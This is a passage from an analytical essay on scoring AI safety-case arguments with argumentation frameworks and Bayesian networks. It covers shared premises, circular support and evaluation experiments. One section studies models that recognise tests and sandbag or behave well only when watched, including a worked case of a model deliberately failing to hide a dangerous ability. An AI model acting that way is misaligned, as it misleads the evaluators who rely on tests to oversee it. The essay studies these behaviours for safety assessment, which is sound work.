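Alfano and colleagues designed a new rule to avoid three results of existing rules that they found counterintuitive. Under the Euler-based and neural-network rules, a claim with a base score of 1 keeps that score whatever the arguments for or against it. Under DF-QuAD, full-strength arguments on both sides cancel out, however many each side has. Any rule that adds up argument strengths depends only on the difference between total support and total attack, so if all arguments are equally strong, 102 attackers against 100 supporters have the same effect as two attackers against none.

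Their double-ReLU semantics divides by the total amount of argument on both sides:

u = t × |t| / (total support + total attack)

The name comes from a function in neural networks that cuts off values beyond a limit. With their default weighting, the formula simplifies to:

final strength = b + u / 2, cut off at 0 and 1

For the claim with a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.6, u is 0.04 / 1.4, so the final strength is 0.51. A claim with a base score of 0.5 falls to zero with two full-strength attackers and no supporters, but only to 0.49 with 102 attackers and 100 supporters. A second version divides by the larger of the two totals instead of their sum.

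Dividing by the total fixes the case of the evenly split debate, but it also lets a developer manipulate the score. Suppose one full-strength objection lowers a claim's score from 0.9 to 0.40. If the developer then adds four more full-strength objections and four equally strong supporting arguments, the score recovers to 0.84, even though nobody has answered the original objection. The recovery might be fair in a public debate, since the two sides are nearly level, but in a safety case it rewards the developer for padding the case with more arguments.

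The first of the three repairs is also questionable if the scores are meant as probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence the assessor thought possible can change a prior of exactly 1, so a claim that starts with a score of 1 should keep it, and the mistake was assigning that score initially.

### Support is not the same as a sub-claim

Each supporter in a QBAF strengthens the claim on its own, whereas a safety case often needs all of its sub-claims to be true. Suppose an assessor again gives the cyber template's conventional branch 0.95 and its novel branch 0.5. If the developer enters them as supporters of a top claim with a base score of 0.5, DF-QuAD gives the top claim 0.99, although confidence in it can't exceed 50% because it needs both branches to hold.

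Under DF-QuAD, the developer can avoid this by giving the top claim a base score of 1 and entering the doubts as attackers with scores of 0.05 and 0.5. The final strength is then 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, which matches the product rule for independent sub-claims. The same graph scores 0.77 under quadratic energy and 1 under the Euler-based semantics, so of these three rules, only DF-QuAD reproduces the product.

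Rapberger and colleagues offer a more general remedy, which puts the base scores on assumptions and lets a set of assumptions support or attack jointly. In their example, a picnic is a bad idea if rain is forecast and no friends are around, but neither condition is enough alone. A developer could represent a step of a safety case the same way, with its sub-claims and side-claim as a single joint supporter.

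### The probability that an argument is present, or believed

Probabilistic argumentation attaches probabilities instead of base scores to Dung's networks. *Probabilistic Deduction* (2022) distinguishes two forms by what is uncertain. In the constellations approach, it is uncertain which arguments exist in a given context. In the epistemic approach, the network is fixed, and the uncertainty is about how far to believe each argument.

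A constellation is one possible version of the network, containing some of the arguments and not others, and each version has a probability. An assessor finds the probability that an argument is acceptable by applying Dung's theory to every version and adding up the probabilities of those in which the argument is accepted. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) recommends this approach when one person doesn't know which arguments another is aware of, which is roughly the position of a developer preparing for a hostile review.

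Return to the hacking test. Suppose A is certainly present, B is present with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.5, and that B and C are independent. There are four versions of the network:

| Version | Probability | Is A acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | Yes, because C defeats B |
| A and B | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | No |
| A and C | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | Yes |
| A alone | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | Yes |

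A is acceptable with probability 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7. DF-QuAD gives the same answer if we use the probabilities as base scores. C has no attackers, so it stays at 0.5. B falls to 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3, and A falls to 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7. A scores 0.81 under quadratic energy and stays at 1 under the Euler-based semantics.

The agreement between constellations and DF-QuAD is no accident. An argument is acceptable if it is present and none of its attackers is acceptable. If the attackers are independent, the probability of this is:

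P(present) × (1 − P(first attacker acceptable)) × … × (1 − P(last attacker acceptable))

With no supporters, the DF-QuAD formula reduces to this, with the base score in place of the probability of being present. The two therefore agree at every step, as long as the graph contains only attacks, the arguments are present independently of one another, and the graph is a tree in which each argument attacks at most one other. Without the tree condition, an argument could attack two others that both bear on A, and DF-QuAD can then count it twice. The two can also disagree when the graph includes supports, because Dung's theory doesn't include them and researchers interpret them in different ways.

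The constellation approach can handle dependence between arguments, but it takes a lot of computation. The number of versions of the network doubles with every uncertain argument, so 30 uncertain arguments give more than a billion versions. *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach* (2024) reduces the work by simplifying the network first and then solving it in small overlapping pieces. It also discusses how to extend the method to arguments that are not independent. Much of the appeal of a gradual semantics is that it needs only one pass through a graph without cycles.

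The epistemic approach treats the same numbers as degrees of belief. Researchers usually require these beliefs to be consistent with the attacks. For instance, belief in an argument and belief in its attacker can't add up to more than 1. Under that rule, an assessor can't hold beliefs of 1.0 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.5 in C together. If the assessor lowers B to 0.3, A can be at most 0.7 but could be lower, because the attacks limit beliefs without determining exact values.

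*A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (2017) shows how to combine the two approaches, since someone can be unsure both which network is right and how far to believe its arguments. For example, a safety assessor may be unsure whether a rumoured jailbreak exists and how much it would show if it did.

### Is a final strength a probability?

DF-QuAD's match with constellations is the best evidence that a final strength can be read as a probability. On an attack-only tree with independent arguments, an argument's final strength is the probability that it survives the objections to it. The neural-network rule has an even closer link to Bayes' rule. It converts the base score to odds, takes the logarithm, adds the strengths of the supporters and subtracts those of the attackers. Bayes' rule does the same with independent pieces of evidence, except that it adds the logarithm of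 each likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, a low test score was 4.75 times as likely from a model without the dangerous ability, and the natural logarithm of 4.75 is 1.56. If a version of the rule with weighted links gave the low score a weight of 1.56 as a supporter, it would move the claim from 0.50 to 0.83, as Bayes' rule did.

However, the probability that an argument survives objections can differ from the probability that its conclusion is true. In the hacking example, A survives with probability 0.7, but if it fails because the prompting was poor, the model may still lack the ability. In the earlier figures for an elicitation objection, confidence in the inability claim was 91% if elicitation was adequate and 53% if it wasn't. Weighting those by 0.7 and 0.3 gives about 80%. A decision-maker who treated A's strength of 0.7 as confidence in the claim would underestimate that confidence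 by about ten percentage points.

Support creates the opposite problem, because a base score usually measures how credible an argument is, and a credible argument can be weak evidence. For example, an assessor may be certain that a model failed a test. If the assessor enters that fact as a supporter with a score of 1, DF-QuAD raises the claim that the model lacks the capability from 0.5 to 1, even if capable models fail the test as often as incapable ones. The assessor has to build relevance into the base score, but none of the three main rules includes a method for doing so.

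DF-QuAD sometimes matches a probability calculation at only one base score. For example, the scores of the claim's supporter, 0.8, and attacker, 0.6, can be treated as independent probabilities that each argument is sound. The claim is true if only the supporter is sound, false if only the attacker is sound, and as likely as its base score if both or neither are sound. These cases have probabilities of 0.32, 0.12 and 0.56. With a base score of 0.5, the claim is true with probability 0.32 + 0.56 × 0.5, or 0.60, which is also DF-QuAD's result. With a base score of 0.9, the probability calculation lowers confidence to 0.82, while DF-QuAD raises it to 0.92.

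The base scores may not be probabilities. Mossakowski and Neuhaus mention weights derived from votes or search results, and no rule can turn a vote share into the probability that a claim is true. It is safest to treat a final strength as a probability only when someone has stated a probabilistic model and shown that the rule computes it. Another option is to test the scores against outcomes, as forecasters do, and recalibrate them, but this requires many claims whose truth later becomes known.

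### Experiments with argumentative language models

Such tests exist for simple factual claims. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had a language model write arguments for and against a claim and scored the resulting graph. In the basic version, the claim gets one supporter and one attacker. At depth 2, each of these also gets a supporter and an attacker. The model outputs a confidence value for each argument, which becomes the argument's base score, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength. The system labels the claim true if its strength is above 0.5.

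This approach is attractive because a person can see which argument decided the answer and challenge it. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web version in which users can change a base score or add an argument and watch the verdict change. The app offers all three main rules.

Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, report that the original system was about as accurate as asking a model directly or having it reason step by step. They then tested where the base scores should come from, using 36 combinations of three small models, three datasets, two depths and two ways of scoring the main claim. Each combination was tested on 500 claims. The datasets cover common misconceptions (TruthfulClaim), questions that need several steps of reasoning (StrategyClaim) and medicine (MedClaim).

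Asking the model directly for a confidence score was the most accurate method in 25 of 36 settings, including one tie, and wasn't significantly worse than the best method in the other 11. The alternatives were more elaborate. Semantic entropy, for example, samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Zhou and colleagues ran each setting only once. They also treated final strengths as probabilities and calculated Brier scores, and asking directly scored best in half the settings.

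The results also suggest that much of the accuracy comes from the model's rating of the claim. With GPT-4o-mini at depth 1, fixing the claim's base score at 0.5 gave accuracies of 74.8%, 64.6% and 63.8% on the three datasets. When the model set the base score instead, these rose to 81.6%, 74.2% and 71.8%. The supporting and attacking arguments came from the same procedure in both cases.

In *MArgE*, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with arguments from several models. Three small open models each write a tree of arguments, the system merges the trees, and GPT-4o-mini scores every argument for relevance, factuality and ambiguity. DF-QuAD then combines the scores of the supporting and attacking arguments into a final score for the claim. Half the claims in each test set are true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

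| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| MArgE, claim fixed at 0.5, depth 1 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| MArgE, GPT-4o-mini also rates the claim, depth 2 | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

Letting GPT-4o-mini rate the claim added about 13 percentage points on average. Combining the arguments with that rating did 3.5 points and 1 point better than GPT-4o-mini alone on two datasets, but 2.7 points worse on medicine. Ng and colleagues suggest that the small models lacked the specialised knowledge to argue well about medicine. If so, weak arguments can make a scorer do worse than it would without them.

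They also compared MArgE with free-form debates between two small models, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The debate results depended heavily on which model argued which side. With one pair of models, accuracy on TruthfulClaim ranged from 59.4% to 84.2% depending on which model defended the truth and which spoke first. MArgE scored about 82% with the same pair.

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond true-or-false claims. Three instances of a model act as experts and propose answers to a question. The system builds a separate argument tree for each answer and picks the strongest answer. If a separate judgement by the model disagrees, a correction step can change the choice. The table compares the final accuracy under DF-QuAD with the best of four baselines. Each baseline used GPT-4o-mini with one of two prompts and took either a single response or the majority vote of three.

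| Benchmark | Best baseline | ARGORA |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 61.8% | 63.6% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 82.6% | 88.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| MuSR, object placement | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 54.8% | 56.4% |

Only the gain on TruthfulQA is large. The benchmarks have between 198 and 500 questions, so most of the other differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Picking the best of four baselines after seeing the results also slightly favours the baselines.

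Jin and colleagues also tried other gradual semantics. Before the correction step, DF-QuAD was the best rule on three benchmarks. The best rule beat it by less than a point on three others and by three points on GPQA Diamond. The choice of rule therefore mattered much less here than in the table of invented cases. Benchmarks like these only require the right answer to score highest, and rules that produce very different numbers can still rank the answers in the same order.

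ARGORA can also show how much each argument matters by deleting one link at a time and recomputing the result. In the hacking example, DF-QuAD gives A a strength of 0.7. Deleting C's attack on B lowers A's strength to 0.4, while deleting B's attack on A raises it to 1. A reviewer of a safety case could use the same method to decide which objection to investigate first.

None of these papers reports a test on a safety case. The closest is a case study in which Jin and colleagues asked several systems whether a report of a ransomware attack was genuine. ARGORA, using three instances of a 14-billion-parameter model, correctly classified the report as fabricated and found the four planted inconsistencies. The same model run as a single instance, a larger open model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro all classified it as genuine. But the case study used only one report, so a system that classified every report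 as fabricated would also have been right.

A test on safety cases would also have to be stricter about the final strength given to each claim. The claim-verification experiments measure accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, so a true claim counts as a success whether its final strength is 0.52 or 0.99. A developer who needs 95% confidence has to know which of those figures to believe, and accuracy at that threshold can't show this.

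## What changes when several arguments share a premise?

Many arguments in an AI safety case depend on the evaluators having drawn out everything the model can do. If they didn't, those arguments fail together. A formula that treats the arguments as independent therefore gives too much credence to a claim that needs only one of them to hold, and too little to a claim that needs them all.

### Two tests that depend on the same elicitation

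Suppose a model fails both of the cyber template's sets of tasks, and the developer argues from the first set that the model can't find vulnerabilities and from the second that it can't exploit them. Each argument has a 90% chance of holding if elicitation was adequate, and neither holds if it wasn't. The assessor is 80% confident that elicitation was adequate, so each argument taken alone has a 72% chance of holding (0.8 × 0.9).

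If the developer only claims that the model can't carry out a whole attack by itself, either argument is enough, because an attack requires both abilities. An assessor who assumes the arguments are independent gets 1 − 0.28², or 92%. But both arguments fail whenever elicitation was poor, so the correct figure is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1²), or 79%.

If the developer claims that the model can't help a human attacker with either step, both arguments have to hold. Independence now gives 0.72², or 52%, and the correct figure is 0.8 × 0.9², or 65%. (All these figures are minimums for confidence in the claim itself, since a model may lack an ability even if the argument for saying so is bad.)

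Both errors are 13 percentage points, and the two errors are always equal for a pair of arguments. The chance that at least one argument holds is the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both hold. So anything that makes the arguments succeed or fail together raises the chance that both hold and lowers the chance that at least one does by the same amount. The table keeps each argument at 72% and changes only how their failures are related. Its first and last rows are the Fréchet bounds.

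| How the arguments fail | At least one holds | Both hold |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 100% | 44% |
| Independently | 92% | 52% |
| Partly through poor elicitation | 79% | 65% |
| Always together | 72% | 72% |

The errors grow as the developer adds arguments. With five arguments like these, assuming independence gives a 99.8% chance that at least one holds, while the correct figure can't rise above 80%. If the claim needs all five, assuming independence gives 19%, while the correct figure is 47%. The product rule may therefore give long safety cases very low confidence partly because it counts one shared doubt many times.

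Ignoring the shared premise can also lead a developer to spend money on the wrong improvement. In the earlier case where one of two arguments is enough, the developer might choose between raising confidence in elicitation from 80% to 90% and improving both tests so that each argument holds 99% of the time when elicitation is adequate. If the arguments are treated as independent, the two options look about equally good, adding about four and three and a half percentage points to the probability that at least one argument holds. Once the shared premise is taken into account, better elicitation adds about ten points and better tests add less than one.

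### The same fault in an argument graph

DF-QuAD makes this mistake whenever one argument affects another by two routes. Suppose argument A is that a low test score shows a model can't find vulnerabilities, and it has a base score of 1. Two objections attack A, one that the prompts were badly worded and the other that the evaluators gave the model the wrong tools. Each has a base score of 0.6. Argument C is that an audit of the whole test setup found nothing wrong with the prompts or the tools. It has a base score of 0.5 and attacks both objections.

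DF-QuAD lowers each objection to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and A to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The constellation calculation considers each possible version of the network. If the audit is present, it defeats both objections and A is acceptable. If the audit is absent, A is acceptable only when both objections are also absent, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The total probability that A is acceptable is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.58. DF-QuAD's figure is too low because A needs both objections to fail, and DF-QuAD treats the audit as if it could be present for one objection and absent for the other.

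With supporters, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose the claim about a whole attack has a base score of 0 and two supporters at 0.9, and the objection that elicitation was poor, scored at 0.2, attacks both supporters. Each supporter falls to 0.72, and DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.92, the same overestimate as before.

An assessor can fix this by scoring the graph twice, once with the shared argument at 1 and once with it at 0, and averaging the results, weighted by the shared argument's probability. For the audit, A scores 1 in one run and 0.16 in the other, which average to 0.58. The method works if the rest of the graph is a tree of independent attacks, but each additional shared argument doubles the number of runs.

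### Doubting independence without saying why

In the earlier software example, testing gave 95% confidence and static analysis gave 90%. If the two methods are independent, multiplying the doubts leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. Allowing a 10% chance that they aren't independent lowers this to about 99%, provided the assessor would still have the 95% confidence from testing if they weren't.

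Even 99% may be too high, because it assumes that the methods are either completely independent or completely redundant. Suppose instead that both teams examined the same build of the software, and the assessor is 96% sure that this is the build the company will ship. If it isn't, neither result counts for anything. To be 95% confident in the testing overall, the assessor must think it has a 99.0% chance of being right when the build is correct. The corresponding figure for static analysis is 93.75%. The chance that at least one is right is then:

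0.96 × [1 − (0.0104 × 0.0625)] = 95.9%

The doubt is 4.1%, about eight times the 0.5% we get by multiplying. Static analysis has raised confidence by less than one percentage point, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about the build. A developer could remove that doubt by checking which build the teams used, but has no reason to check if the side-claim is only "the methods are independent, 90%".

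When nobody can identify the shared premises, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying different assumptions about dependence to see whether the result changes much. This matters most when confidence is low. If confidence in each of two sub-claims is 49%, multiplying the doubts gives a combined confidence of 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. They also suggest developing a theory of what each method can detect. Engineers already know that certain kinds of unit testing catch certain kinds of fault. If static analysis can be shown to catch others, the developer can defend the combination without assuming independence.

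### A common node in a Bayesian network

Bayesian networks handle a shared premise by making it a node with arrows to everything that depends on it. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a program that passed its tests, that node is the specification behind both the program and the test oracle (the standard for marking the tests). They use these invented probabilities:

- The specification has a 99% chance of being correct.
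- The program has a 99% chance of being correct if the specification is, and 50% otherwise.
- The oracle has about a 98% chance of being correct if the specification is, and about 1% otherwise.
- With a correct oracle, a correct program always passes and an incorrect one passes 5% of the time.
- With a faulty oracle, a correct program passes 50% of the time and an incorrect one passes 86% of the time.

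Among 10,000 such programs, 99 of the 9,900 with a correct specification would be incorrect, as would 50 of the 100 with an incorrect specification. A third of these 149 incorrect programs therefore have an incorrect specification, compared with only 1% of all programs. Because of this, 52 of the 149 have a faulty oracle. About 5 of the 97 incorrect programs with a correct oracle pass the tests, as do 44 of the 52 with a faulty one, so an incorrect program has a 33% chance of passing overall.

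An assessor who treated the oracle as unrelated to the program would expect only about 5 of the 149 to have a faulty oracle, and would put that chance at 8%. After a pass, their doubt that the program is correct would be 0.12%, whereas the network gives 0.51%.

Bloomfield and Rushby then add a check on the specification before testing starts. Reviewers rate how easy it is to test, and 95% of correct specifications get a high rating, compared with 20% of incorrect ones. If the developer goes ahead only after a high rating, an incorrect program's chance of passing falls from 33% to 13%, and the doubt left after a pass falls from 0.51% to 0.15%. The tests don't change, and most of the improvement comes from rejecting incorrect specifications, which would have misled both the programmers and the testers.

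The original table seems to contain a mistake. It gives an incorrect program a 30% chance of passing with a faulty oracle, but the published results match 86%. With 30%, an incorrect program's overall chance of passing would be 14% instead of 33%. The software may have rescaled two entries that didn't add up to 100%, since 30 / (30 + 5) is 86%. No decision depends on these figures, which Bloomfield and Rushby say they "plucked from the air". But both 14% and 33% look reasonable, and a reader would have to recalculate the whole network to notice the discrepancy.

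### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a similar network using algebra to see why it gave the results it did. A multi-legged argument supports one claim with two or more separate lines of reasoning, called legs. In their example, the claim is that a safety system fails less than once per thousand demands. The first leg is a long run of tests without a failure, and the second is a formal verification that the system matches its specification. They assume, pessimistically, that any system will pass verification against an incorrect specification and will pass tests marked by an incorrect oracle.

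A second leg often helps. In one example, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%, though multiplying the doubts would give 1.4%.

How much the second leg helps can depend almost entirely on the link between the oracle and the specification. In another example, the specification has an 80% chance of being correct. If the oracle is always correct when the specification is wrong, the doubt left after both legs is 0.022%. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, the doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as much. The oracle can have an 80% chance of being correct in both cases, so an assessor who estimated the specification and the oracle separately could not tell which case they were in.

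Littlewood and Wright also found that adding a favourable result can reduce confidence:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| System passes verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Successful tests and successful verification each raise confidence on their own, but someone who has already seen the test results becomes less confident on learning that the system also passed verification. In this example, only a perfect system can pass verification against a correct specification, and the assessor thinks perfection is very unlikely. A system would pass less than 1% of the time if its specification were correct, but always if it were incorrect. The pass therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is almost certainly wrong too, and the 10,006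 successful tests provide very little evidence.

Testing alone can have the same effect. In another of their examples, 17,921 tests without a failure lower confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%. The assessor had expected a good system to fail about once in 2,500 demands, or about seven times in these tests, so the absence of failures raises the chance that the oracle is faulty from 0.6% to 47%.

Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold some of the beliefs needed for these results, such as near-certainty that a specification is correct, and they take no position on whether the effect occurs in practice. They also failed to find a case in which successful tests lowered confidence after a successful verification. They are firmer in warning against trusting the output of a Bayesian network that nobody has analysed, because someone who only ran the software would see confidence fall without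 knowing whether to believe the result.

In an AI version, suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model without the ability would normally solve a few easy tasks, and has only a 2% chance of scoring zero. A model with the ability has a 30% chance of deliberately failing everything. If the model scores zero, confidence that it lacks the ability falls from 80% to 21%. A model that solved the easy tasks and failed the hard ones would look safer, but a model that hid its ability more carefully would also do this.

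### The premise behind most AI evaluations

Evaluators usually assume that a model behaves in tests as it would in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations as the main evidence for safety cases across the industry, and lists several ways this assumption can fail. A model that recognises a capability test might underperform on purpose, or cheat. In a test of its behaviour, it might act well because someone is watching, or badly because it can tell that nothing in a simulation has consequences. An inability argument and a trustworthiness argument can therefore fail for the same reason, even though a developer might present the second as a fallback for the first.

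Li and colleagues tested whether 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. Given one of each at random, the models would rank the evaluation as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three closed-model families they compared, the newest model did best. Part of the measured difference came from which company's model had written the real transcripts, and the researchers could only partly correct for this. Because they asked the models directly, the results show that models can recognise a test when prompted, but not whether they do so unprompted or change their behaviour.

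Other researchers have looked at behaviour, with mixed results. In *Value Leakage* (2026), adding a sentence that told models the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the measured bias in almost all the models tested. Without that sentence, most models had shown little sign of suspecting a test. The original measurements may therefore have been sound, but a more recognisable test would have made the models look less biased than they are.

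On the other side, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or deleting remarks about being tested in open-weight models' reasoning had at most small effects on their answers. It also cites experiments in which altering models' internal representations of being tested did change safety-relevant behaviour, by amounts and in directions that differed between models. These findings are compatible if a model's written remarks about being tested affect its behaviour less than its internal representations do. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) accordingly argues for distinguishing between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it.

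This makes it hard to check the premise by reading a model's reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models very rarely mentioned being tested in its evaluations, but that they were probably sometimes aware of it without showing it. Frequent mentions are more informative. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model said so often that it was being evaluated. That seems right if the evaluator thought the shared premise had failed, since more tests of the same kind would have added almost nothing.

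*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". It describes one workaround by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside assessors often lack. The researchers had also created the hidden behaviour themselves, so an assessor would need a further argument that the method works on behaviour nobody knows about.

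The methods that developers use to make models safe can share premises too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. (This is Leonard Dung, not the Dung of argumentation frameworks.) If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard would. The real correlation is probably somewhere in between, but even a small overlap greatly raises the risk. If there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats every safeguard, the chance that they all fail is about 1%, which is 100 million times the independent figure.

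Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one share five of the seven conditions. For example, all three could fail if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer was about as hard as producing it. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalised from its safety training in a dangerous way. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and its details are shaky. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark it as free of both in their table. The overlap between the three training methods is better founded, since all three give feedback to a model that has already had the same kind of initial training.

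Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions to one that fails less often. The elicitation example supports this. Two arguments that depended on elicitation gave a 79.2% chance that at least one held, and a third of the same kind and quality would raise this only to 79.9%. An argument that holds just 60% of the time, but doesn't depend on elicitation, would raise it to 92%. Such an argument may be hard to find, because evidence that avoids one shared premise can depend on another. Dung and Mai think that a technique based on a model's internal representations could still fail if the model had learned to deceive before anyone applied the technique.

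## What happens when arguments depend on each other in a circle?

When arguments depend on each other in a circle, tracing one back eventually leads to the argument itself. An assessor therefore can't trace them back to a premise and estimate it separately, as they could if the arguments only shared a premise. In a safety case, this can happen when evidence depends on the claim it is meant to test, when two claims support each other, or when two arguments attack each other.

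### A test that assumes its own result

In Barrett and colleagues' example, the evaluation is circular because its designers assumed that AI systems lack the ability being tested. The circularity is hard to spot because the diagram of the argument shows support running only from the test to the claim.

The assumption can enter through ordinary design choices. Suppose the designers believe that no model can carry out a long attack, so they set only short tasks and stop each run after ten minutes. An assessor starts out 80% confident that the model lacks the ability. From the published description, they estimate that a low score is 4.75 times as likely from a model without the ability as from one with it, so a low score raises their confidence to 95%. But if the short runs make both kinds of model equally likely to score low, their confidence should stay at 80%. The extra 15 points come from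 the designers' opinion, which the assessor has mistaken for a measurement. A second team might then cite the low score as a reason to keep its own runs short.

An assumption like this doesn't always ruin a test. If evaluators leave out the hard tasks because they expect the model to fail, and it then solves every task they set, the result is evidence against their assumption. The damage depends on how often a capable model would score low. Evaluators can investigate that by giving the same test to a model they have trained to have the ability. If that model also scores low, a low score from the developer's model is very weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

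### Two claims that support each other

A developer might argue that its evaluators drew out everything a model can do, because the model is too weak to hide its abilities. If asked how it knows the model is too weak, the developer might reply that thorough tests found no sign that the model could hide anything. Each claim is then supported only by the other.

If two claims support each other and both have a base score of 0.5, DF-QuAD sets each claim's new score to 0.5 plus half the other's current score. Both scores rise to 0.75, then 0.875, then 0.94, and eventually approach 1. The base scores hardly affect where the claims end up. Two claims with base scores of 0.01 also approach 1, although they need about 460 rounds to pass 0.99. Quadratic energy limits how far a single supporter can raise a claim, so two claims with base scores of 0.5 settle at about 0.65. Under the Euler-based rule,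 they settle at about 0.61.

The circle also weakens the effect of objections. Suppose an objection with a strength of 0.6 attacks the first claim. Without a supporter, DF-QuAD would lower that claim from 0.5 to 0.2. If the two claims support each other, the first ends at 0.6 and the second at 0.8, both above their base scores.

A joint probability distribution doesn't allow this kind of gain. Suppose each claim has a probability of 50%, and that each is 90% likely if the other is true and 10% likely if the other is false. The probability of the first claim is then:

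0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The 50% already takes account of the link between the claims, so mentioning the link again changes nothing. The link matters when new evidence arrives. If an outside test raises credence in the second claim to 80%, credence in the first rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%.

A defender of DF-QuAD could reply that a base score is the chance that a claim has support from outside the circle, not its total probability. On this reading, it is reasonable for mutual support to raise the score somewhat. Suppose each claim has a 50% chance of outside support, these chances are independent, and either claim would be enough to establish the other. The chance that at least one has outside support is 75%, so each claim has a probability of 75%. DF-QuAD gives this figure after one round. It goes wrong in later rounds, when each claim's support comes back to it through the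 other claim and DF-QuAD counts that support again.

*CP-logic* (2009) describes a formal language for causes that blocks this kind of feedback. In its example, pneumonia causes angina with probability 0.2, and angina causes pneumonia with probability 0.3. Whatever these probabilities are, a patient gets neither illness unless an outside cause produces one of them first. If outside causes independently give 10% of patients angina and 5% pneumonia, the loop raises the totals to 10.9% for angina and 7.9% for pneumonia, and no further.

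### How evidence comes back round a loop

Belief propagation, an algorithm that Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, handles the feedback problem by restricting the messages between claims. Each claim tells its neighbours about the evidence it has received, but leaves out of each message whatever came from that neighbour. On a tree, this prevents evidence from returning to where it started.

When three or more claims form a loop, evidence from one claim can return to it by another route. This can happen even in a Bayesian network, since the rule against cycles applies only to paths that follow the arrows. Researchers often run belief propagation on such graphs anyway, and call it loopy belief propagation. Engineers use it successfully to decode error-correcting codes.

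Loopy belief propagation counts evidence twice when, for example, three claims form a ring. For each pair, agreement (both true or both false) has nine times the weight of disagreement, and every claim starts at 50%. Evidence then arrives that is four times as likely if claim A is true as if A is false. An exact calculation puts A's probability at 80%. Loopy belief propagation passes the evidence from A to B, then in weaker form to C, and in still weaker form back to A, where it counts the evidence as new. It also passes the same evidence around the ring in the opposite direction. After one trip around the ring, A's probability has risen to 93%, and it settles at about 96%.

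Human assessors can make the same mistake. One team may cite a second team's report, the second may cite a third, and the third may have relied on the first. If the first team then treats the third report as independent confirmation, it counts its own evidence twice.

### Two arguments that attack each other

Suppose two teams test the same model. One finds a dangerous ability and argues that the other team's test software was broken. The other finds nothing and argues that the first team graded the answers wrongly. Each argument attacks the other, and an assessor gives both a base score of 1.

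When two arguments attack each other and both start with a score of 1, DF-QuAD sets each new score to 1 minus the other's current score. If the assessor updates both at once, both scores fall to 0, return to 1 and keep flipping. If the assessor updates one argument first, that argument falls to 0 and the other stays at 1, so the order of calculation determines which team wins.

Potyka avoids the flipping by changing the scores gradually. At every moment, each score moves towards the value the rule would give it, at a speed equal to the remaining distance. The ordinary method is a crude version of this process that jumps the whole distance at once. With gradual updates from the same starting scores, both teams' arguments settle at 0.5.

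The even split comes from starting both arguments at the same score, though it looks like a sensible answer to an evenly matched dispute. The DF-QuAD equations only require the two scores to add up to 1, so 0.9 and 0.1 would satisfy them equally well.

If both base scores are 0.9, the ordinary method does settle, at 0.47 for each argument, though it takes about 36 rounds to get within 0.01 of that figure. Raising one base score to 0.99 changes the results to 0.91 and 0.08. Few assessors could defend the difference between 0.90 and 0.99, yet here it is enough to make one argument score far higher than the other.

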